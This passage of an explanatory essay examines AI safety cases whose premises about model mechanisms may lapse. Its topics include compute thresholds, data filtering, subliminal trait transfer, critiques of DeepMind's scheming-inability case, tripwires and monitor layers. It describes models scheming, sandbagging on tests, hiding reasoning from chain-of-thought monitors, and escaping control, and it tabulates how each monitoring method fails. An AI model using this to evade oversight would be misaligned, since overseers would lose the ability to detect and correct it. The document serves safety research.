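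| 1,000 attempts of 32,000 tokens each | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1.4 million |

If a model succeeds at a task once in 500 attempts, 1,000 attempts give an 86% chance of at least one success, which a user who can check the results can then identify. The EU's computation total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, and California's includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the computation users run afterwards, such as these repeated attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that thresholds based on training computation become less meaningful as developers move computation from training to use.

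Defenders of the thresholds reply that nobody should treat them as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training computation as a first filter to pick out models that need closer testing. Developers can estimate training computation before training begins, and the filter spares small companies from rules they don't need. Extra computation at the time of use also works best on a model that is already good, and the leading developers' largest models will generally be above the threshold anyway. The weakness therefore matters most for smaller models that are cheap to train and run.

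Another reply is that heavy use costs money every time. This holds for long tasks run for many users, but not for a single hard problem. At R1's launch price of about $2.19 per million tokens, the thousand attempts in the table would cost around $70.

The two laws differ in how easily officials can correct for this. The EU's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, including test results and the number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the category. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no comparable way to bring in a smaller model. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

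### Removing knowledge from training data

Developers can also support an inability argument by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can filter the training text or try to make a finished model forget. Clymer and colleagues give the example of erasing knowledge about bioweapons and continually checking that the model has not reacquired it. This argument assumes that a model learns a fact or a tendency from text that openly contains it.

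Filtering training data can work quite well. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. The models substantially resisted relearning it, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the result is less reassuring for a model with a search tool.

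Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, they fine-tuned OpenAI models on distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". Working out which city it was required combining several examples. A city about 5,800 km from New York could be anywhere on a circle around New York. If it is also about 9,700 km from Tokyo, at most two points remain, and a third distance usually settles which one is correct. After fine-tuning, a model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or any written reasoning.

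This was one of five kinds of task. In another, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. In a third, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. The hints were also much more concentrated than in ordinary training text, where a few clues about a dangerous method might be spread over trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire a missing fact this way, but not how often this would happen after careful filtering.

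In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

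They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, this time also removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

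A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how training on numbers alone can pass a liking for owls from a teacher to a student. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls equals *u*, and its output on number tasks equals *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *u* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match that number output. Gradient descent raises *u* and *v* equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the liking instead equaled *u* − *v*, the same training would leave the student's liking at 0.

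These results also bear on Anthropic's premise about signs in training data. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models early in training, and that training on a model's outputs often passes on its tendencies. Anthropic left this natural kind of transfer out of its pathway about poisoned data because the transfer does not involve a misaligned act by the model. A monitor that looks for bad behaviour in each transcript could miss a trait passed on this way. However, the earlier model must already have the trait, so testing that model thoroughly may reveal it even if reading its outputs does not.

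### Criticism from safety engineers

In April 2026, six reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the stronger claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

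The reviewers judged evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose someone is 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises that confidence to about 99%. If it would fail half the time, because it uses a method the test does not cover or is deliberately holding back, a failure raises confidence only to 88%. The reviewers gave no numbers in the main text because they thought any estimates would be too subjective.

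They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how easily a deliberate saboteur could avoid detection, but in each case a single bad change passed ordinary checks and caused the damage.

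The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid, because DeepMind, like other developers, is trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine it. They applied the standards of a real deployment decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the document for one or meant it only as research. Some of their criticisms may therefore be harsh for an exploratory paper.

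Other critics object to the timing of these cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, whereas in aviation or nuclear power the case develops with the system from its first design until its retirement. Engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its test flights. On this view, before building an architecture that makes reasoning harder to read, a developer should consider its risks, because a case written just before release comes too late to influence that choice.

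Even a good safety case may not describe the system for long. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build products on models that other firms maintain and may update without notice. Engineers in older industries could usually assume that an approved design would stay the same until the next formal change, but a hospital using a chatbot through another company's service may not learn that the underlying model now reasons differently.

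In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four new co-authors worry that the people who approve safety cases may not understand them. A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but it is weaker evidence now that companies work under great time pressure and AI can produce a coherent case that nobody has thought through. They suggest testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and revise it when the evidence changes. They designed such tests for two trial scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone.

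## Writing safety cases that allow for a change of mechanism

A safety case that depends on a mechanism premise can still be useful if its writers allow for the premise becoming false while the system is in use. They can do this in several ways, which simple arithmetic helps to compare.

### What a lapsed premise does to the risk

When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about studies of whether particle accelerators could threaten humanity. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

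P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The formula works for mechanism premises too. Take a company whose AI agent is safe mainly because it has to write down any long plan, where a monitor can read it. Suppose that the risk of serious harm before the next review is 0.1% if that premise holds and 5% if it lapses, and that there is a 10% chance of a lapse. The total risk is

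0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

About 85% of this comes from the possible lapse, so more evidence of the usual kind hardly helps. If better safeguards cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only to 0.51%. Halving the chance of a lapse would reduce it to 0.35%.

The company could also set a tripwire, a measurement it has agreed in advance to act on. Suppose the tripwire catches 80% of lapses, and the company then restores the risk to 0.1%. That leaves a 2% chance of an undetected lapse, and the total is

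0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%

or about 0.2%. These results depend heavily on the 10%, which is the hardest of the numbers to know:

| Chance of a lapse | Total risk without a tripwire | Total risk with the tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| 14% | 0.79% | 0.24% |
| 35% | 1.8% | 0.44% |

Each of these rows is defensible. If a premise has survived five reviews, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, that it will fail before the sixth. But the earlier reviews concerned weaker models. The premise that difficult reasoning has to be written down appeared in a paper in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra seriously weakened it 14 months later. If such premises lapse at a steady rate of one every 14 months, the chance of a lapse in any six months is about 35%. But that estimate comes from a single premise, chosen because it had been weakened. In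 March 2026, someone persuaded by evidence that models controlled their written reasoning poorly might have put the chance at 1%.

The 5% is also a guess. Ord and colleagues say that the risk when an argument fails is generally even harder to estimate than the chance that it fails. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which also came without large statistical trials. It argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. Nobody should trust the 0.59% in this example, but the comparison between remedies holds even if that figure has quite large errors.

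### Stating premises and their defeaters

The easiest remedy is to write down each mechanism premise with its defeaters. A defeater is something that, if true, would undo a step in the case. For the company's agent, defeaters include the possibilities that the model can make long plans without writing them down, that training has taught it to write harmless-looking reasoning, and that its supplier has changed it without telling the company.

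*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including its possible impact, the reason for including or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. The reason matters most when the writers dismiss a defeater. Suppose they dismissed silent planning because tests showed that the model could solve only four-minute problems without writing. If a new version solves half-hour problems that way, readers of the record can tell that the dismissal no longer holds. Barrett and colleagues also want whoever approves the system to list what they do not understand about it and say whether that matters.

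Checking the list properly takes much longer than writing it. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each worked about one day a week for three months on a single published case. Two of them went through every element of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. A developer that releases models every few weeks would need many such teams.

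The list can also create false confidence. Writers can pad it with trivial doubts that they easily dismiss. *Defeater Cards* calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains an older term from safety engineering, "paper safety", for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Even honest writers can list only the defeaters they have thought of.

### Testing results, with a margin

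Developers can avoid some premises about mechanism by testing what a system achieves and letting it use any method. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers can give it a realistic network, along with the tools, extra training and repeated attempts that an attacker could provide. If the model gets in, the testers know it has the capability even if they don't know what method it used.

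Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wants something similar on a larger scale. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, he regrets that DARPA never repeated its 2016 contest between automated attackers and defenders. Regular contests would measure which side was ahead, whatever methods each used.

Results are hard to test, though, and rare successes are easy to miss. A model that succeeds on 6% of its attempts has about a 5% chance of failing fifty tasks in a row, so fifty failures are weak evidence of a success rate much below 6%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Some tasks are also too dangerous to set, and choosing a safer proxy task usually reintroduces an assumption about how the model would do the real one.

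When AISI began planning its work on safety cases, it thought that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks. It expected more capable models to need other evidence.

Developers can leave a safety margin for improvement between tests by setting an alert threshold well below the dangerous level. According to *Lessons from External Review*, Google DeepMind used such thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model stayed below one, the company assumed that no model it developed before the next regular test would reach the dangerous level. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which can come without a larger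 training run.

A margin restricts some models that are in fact safe, and it fails if a capability jumps over it. If a developer had considered a model dangerous once it could solve 15-minute mathematics problems without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes would have left a fourfold margin, but Astra then reached about 31 minutes. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, say that ability without written reasoning had for years grown at about half the rate of ability with it, until Astra apparently broke the pattern. Sizing a margin from that earlier growth would have meant assuming that its causes would stay the same.

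### Tripwires and expiry dates

A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep updating while the system is in use. Cârlan and colleagues proposed a version for advanced AI in 2024. Lee and colleagues build on that idea by linking the claims in a case to live measurements, so that a bad reading prompts people to review the claim it affects.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derive safety indicators from the aircraft's safety case and use measurements of them to revise the risk assessment. If the case assumed, say, that the aircraft would stray from its path once in 10,000 journeys, and it strayed five times in the first 1,000, the operators would raise their estimate of the risk without waiting for an accident.

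For a language model, the indicator might be the hardest problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning, or how often a monitor misses misbehaviour that testers have planted. An expiry date covers changes that nobody is measuring. After that date, the developer has to review the case before relying on it again.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each safety certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes require a new evaluation. But it finds no consensus yet on which changes those should be, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a similar gap in a developer's published policy. Under the policy, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but it gives little detail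 on what would make an update necessary.

Sensitive tripwires produce false alarms. If the tripwire in the worked example also goes off in 20% of the periods when the premise still holds, it will go off in 26% of all periods, and only 31% of its alarms will be real. After several false alarms, managers will be tempted to ignore the next alarm or raise the threshold.

A real alarm may also come too late. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its products and plans to withdraw the agent if it detects trouble. They raise three problems of timing: the delay between detection and response, the growth of the agent's capabilities in the meantime, and the code already running in robots that customers have bought. The worked example assumed that the company could immediately bring the risk back to 0.1%, which it could not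 do for those robots.

OpenAI's early-warning test of how well models control their written reasoning is the closest thing to a real trial of a tripwire. When the score jumped in September 2026, the company released Astra anyway, relying on other evidence that the model was safe. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would make it hold a model back.

### Layers with different premises

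No argument can fully allow for the chance that it is wrong, but a second argument can help. Ord and colleagues point out that two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one alone. Suppose the company adds a second safeguard that also has a 10% chance of lapsing, and the risk rises to 5% only if both lapse. If the lapses are independent, both happen 1% of the time and the total risk is 0.15%. If the second safeguard lapses in half the cases where the first does, both lapse 5% of the time and the total risk is 0.35%.

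The layers therefore need different premises. Watts and Sokol compare the main ways of monitoring a model, and their comparison implies something like this:

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The important reasoning appears in the text | The model omits or disguises it |
| Classifiers that read internal values | Labelled examples of the misbehaviour | They miss kinds that nobody anticipated |
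| Tracing the network's internal circuits | Methods that work on the largest models | Researchers struggle to scale them and check the results |
| Watching actions and tool use | The harm is visible in what the model does | Intentions stay hidden until the model acts |

A move to latent reasoning would damage the first method and leave the last mostly intact. A general rise in ability would be worse, because a more capable model may be better both at planning silently and at making a harmful action look ordinary. Extra layers also cost money. Watts and Sokol say that having a language model read another model's reasoning can add 20% to the cost of running the monitored model.

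Sometimes a developer can leave a premise out of a safety case. In his dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan says that people should assume every model can escape its developer's control and copy itself. He says this is partly just caution, but a safety case built on that assumption would not need reopening when somebody found a model that could do it.

### Disclosing the architecture

Outsiders cannot check a premise about how a model works if the developer keeps its design secret. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

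1. Report regularly, with outside verification, how much reasoning or communication between models their architectures could hide. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable outputs.
2. Share their evidence on how easily people can monitor their models, and let outside experts review it and run their own experiments, for example every six months.
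3. Publish a policy on architectures that could hide more reasoning, including how they will trade performance against monitoring.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. Redwood Research argues for including prototypes because outside scientists could then keep up with new designs, and because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

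The proposal tries to protect trade secrets. Verifiers could interview employees without having to see the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's, so readers might learn that a new model was three times as deep as a known one without learning why.

Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an imperfect measure. Several copies of a model could communicate in ways nobody can read by sharing stored internal results, while adding very little depth. Redwood therefore also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, and watching for the first to rise disproportionately. In the proposed stress tests, a model would try to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches, first with a simple instruction, then with a carefully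 optimised prompt, and then after training in concealment. Some training is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the earlier tests.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) uses five indicators to assess what AI companies disclose. They cover outside access to a model's reasoning and architecture, whether the reasoning is readable, whether it reflects what the model computed, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. In an audit that ran to mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them. The companies measure the indicators so differently that outsiders can't easily compare the results.

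Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural information with outside evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, raises another concern. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because publication would put companies under pressure to make the reasoning look good. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, which would address most of this concern.

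If a premise of a safety case no longer holds, disclosure alone does not restore it. OpenAI was unusually open about Astra's reasoning and drew a lot of criticism for what it disclosed, but still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

### Could any case pass?

An obvious objection is that no list of mechanisms can include those nobody has thought of, and the history of unconceived alternatives in science suggests there will be some. If a safety case had to hold for every unknown mechanism, no case would ever pass, and a regulator with that rule would in effect ban useful systems along with dangerous ones. Even ordinary cases are difficult. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a summary of expert opinion, reports that some convincing cases may be possible before AI can cause a catastrophe, but that comprehensive ones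 are unlikely for at least four years.

The objection holds against a rule that demands certainty, but the method in *Lessons from External Review* requires only that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Ord and colleagues accept some remaining risk from flawed arguments if it is small compared with the stakes. In the worked example, undetected lapses still contribute 0.1% after the company adds its tripwire. That might be acceptable for an office assistant whose worst mistake would cost money, but unacceptable for a system that could help start a pandemic.

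A narrower case also has fewer unknowns to cover. If the chance of a lapse in six months is 10% and the rate is steady, the chance in three months is about 5%. A case for three months' use on a closed network is easier to defend than one for indefinite use on the open internet.

It is harder to say who decides which doubts are credible. The reviewer who rejected IBM's statistical translation in 1988 thought the field had settled the question decades earlier, and would surely have removed it from a list of credible defeaters. Reviewers from neighbouring fields would help, since speech recognition researchers took the same idea seriously. Sometimes a safety case should fail. Barrett and colleagues remark that it may be useful to know that we are unable to understand a highly advanced AI.

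### Present methods or a general theory

No safety case covers everything, so researchers also have to decide what to work on while the mechanism may still change. Paul Christiano, who lost the bet about the Mathematical Olympiad, argued in 2016 for working on "prosaic AI", his term for powerful systems that developers build by extending known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Such systems might well come first, and researchers can already experiment on similar ones. They can revise their work if a different kind of system arrives.

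One of Christiano's own projects supports this. In 2017 he and colleagues trained systems to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Developers later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, so it still worked after a considerable change in what they were training. Not every method carries over so well, and revising takes time. Developers had used the written reasoning of models like o1 as a safety measure for only about two years before Astra weakened it.

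Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a much larger change is coming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or less, using very little computing power. He expects it to learn more like the human brain does. His best evidence is the brain itself, which proves that some learning method can produce science and technology without first training on a large collection of other people's answers. If he is right, safety cases for language models cover the wrong kind of system, and tripwires inside today's leading companies may never be triggered.

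One objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but gives some examples, such as wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented many years earlier. Far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are now trying to improve AI, so the comparison overstates his case. The six cases here also count somewhat against his timing, because researchers in a neighbouring field usually knew of the new route, and it usually improved over years. They count much less against his claim that the present method will not be the last, which he maintains in a later interview, where he describes a "qualitatively different next-generation AI".

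Another group of researchers has looked for arguments that hold whatever the mechanism. Their field, agent foundations, is associated mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They ask what would be true of any sufficiently capable agent, such as how it should reason about copies of itself and whether it could have good reason to let people correct it. A theorem about all such agents would still apply if developers changed the architecture.

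Cryptography has a few arguments like this. The one-time pad hides a message by combining it with a random key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. Claude Shannon proved that an intercepted message then reveals nothing about its contents except their length, whatever methods the interceptor uses. Most encryption in daily use is more convenient, but it relies on a premise about attackers' methods, namely that they have no fast way to solve certain problems.

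The one-time pad also shows the drawbacks of such a proof. Its users have to deliver and guard keys as long as all their messages, and the proof doesn't cover stolen keys. Agent foundations has so far produced results about idealised agents, which nobody has turned into a safety case for a real system. In 2024 the institute moved its main effort to policy and public communication because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This is a good reason not to wait for a general theory, but a weak reason to stop looking for one, since very few people have worked in the field.

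### Readable machines or a resilient society

Developers choose their architectures, so they need not treat a change of mechanism as outside their control. They could agree to build only systems that people can oversee. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that have to write out long reasoning, until methods for examining a model's internals give as much insight. In the worked example, this would directly lower the chance of a lapse. According to Kahn, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler commented on the reports about Astra's design before the company had replied to them. He wrote that, if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

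A commitment that holds only "all else equal" is a weak red line, because it doesn't cover a more efficient architecture. The brief also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. And if OpenAI's chief scientist is right that monitoring is getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, a company could follow the recommendation and still lose the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

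Watts and Sokol would go further and design models to be monitored. In their proposed architecture, training confines dangerous knowledge, such as virology, to labelled parts of the network, and does the same as far as possible for skills like deception and long-term strategy. A monitor watches which parts are active. Virology alone might come from a student's homework question, but virology together with evading detection would trigger an alarm, and the system could switch those parts off. The alarm would not depend on what the model wrote. Nobody has built this at the scale of a leading model, and it could fail if the knowledge leaked into unlabelled parts or if the separation made the model perform worse.

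A fourth approach puts much less weight on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, recommend resilience, meaning that society should prepare to limit the damage from harms it cannot foresee. They sort the policies into four groups. Three of them should help however AI develops:

- protecting institutions such as a free press
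- building technical expertise, including in government
- setting up early warnings and defences, such as rules for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group, which includes encouraging competition and releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows which mechanism will produce a new capability. Controls on dangerous biological materials work whether a terrorist got instructions from a language model, some future kind of AI or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few companies reduces resilience because it creates single points of failure. If someone steals a model's weights or an alignment method fails, a society that relied on the restriction has no practice in coping.

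Cotra's best reply is that change may come too fast. She fears that companies will spend a few years using AI mainly to develop better AI, leaving outsiders little to practise on before they suddenly meet the results. If powerful systems were misaligned, they might also work together, and then people could not rely on some of them to keep the others in check. She asks whether Narayanan would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He hopes earlier tests would give warning, and would rather screen materials than stop development, but he accepts that some kind of pause could be justified in that case.

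Claude Mythos Preview has since provided a partial test in cybersecurity, where Narayanan thought defenders were fairly well placed. Defenders used the model to find and fix a great many flaws. But they had time to do so partly because Anthropic restricted access to it, and this restriction helped build resilience even though Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose such measures.

Narayanan's main objection to acting earlier is that a warning with no measurable sign resembles the claim that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning". Cotra responds by proposing a measurable sign. Outsiders would check whether AI companies had begun using their own systems to lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. Narayanan says that finding this would substantially change his views, and that he strongly supports collecting the evidence.
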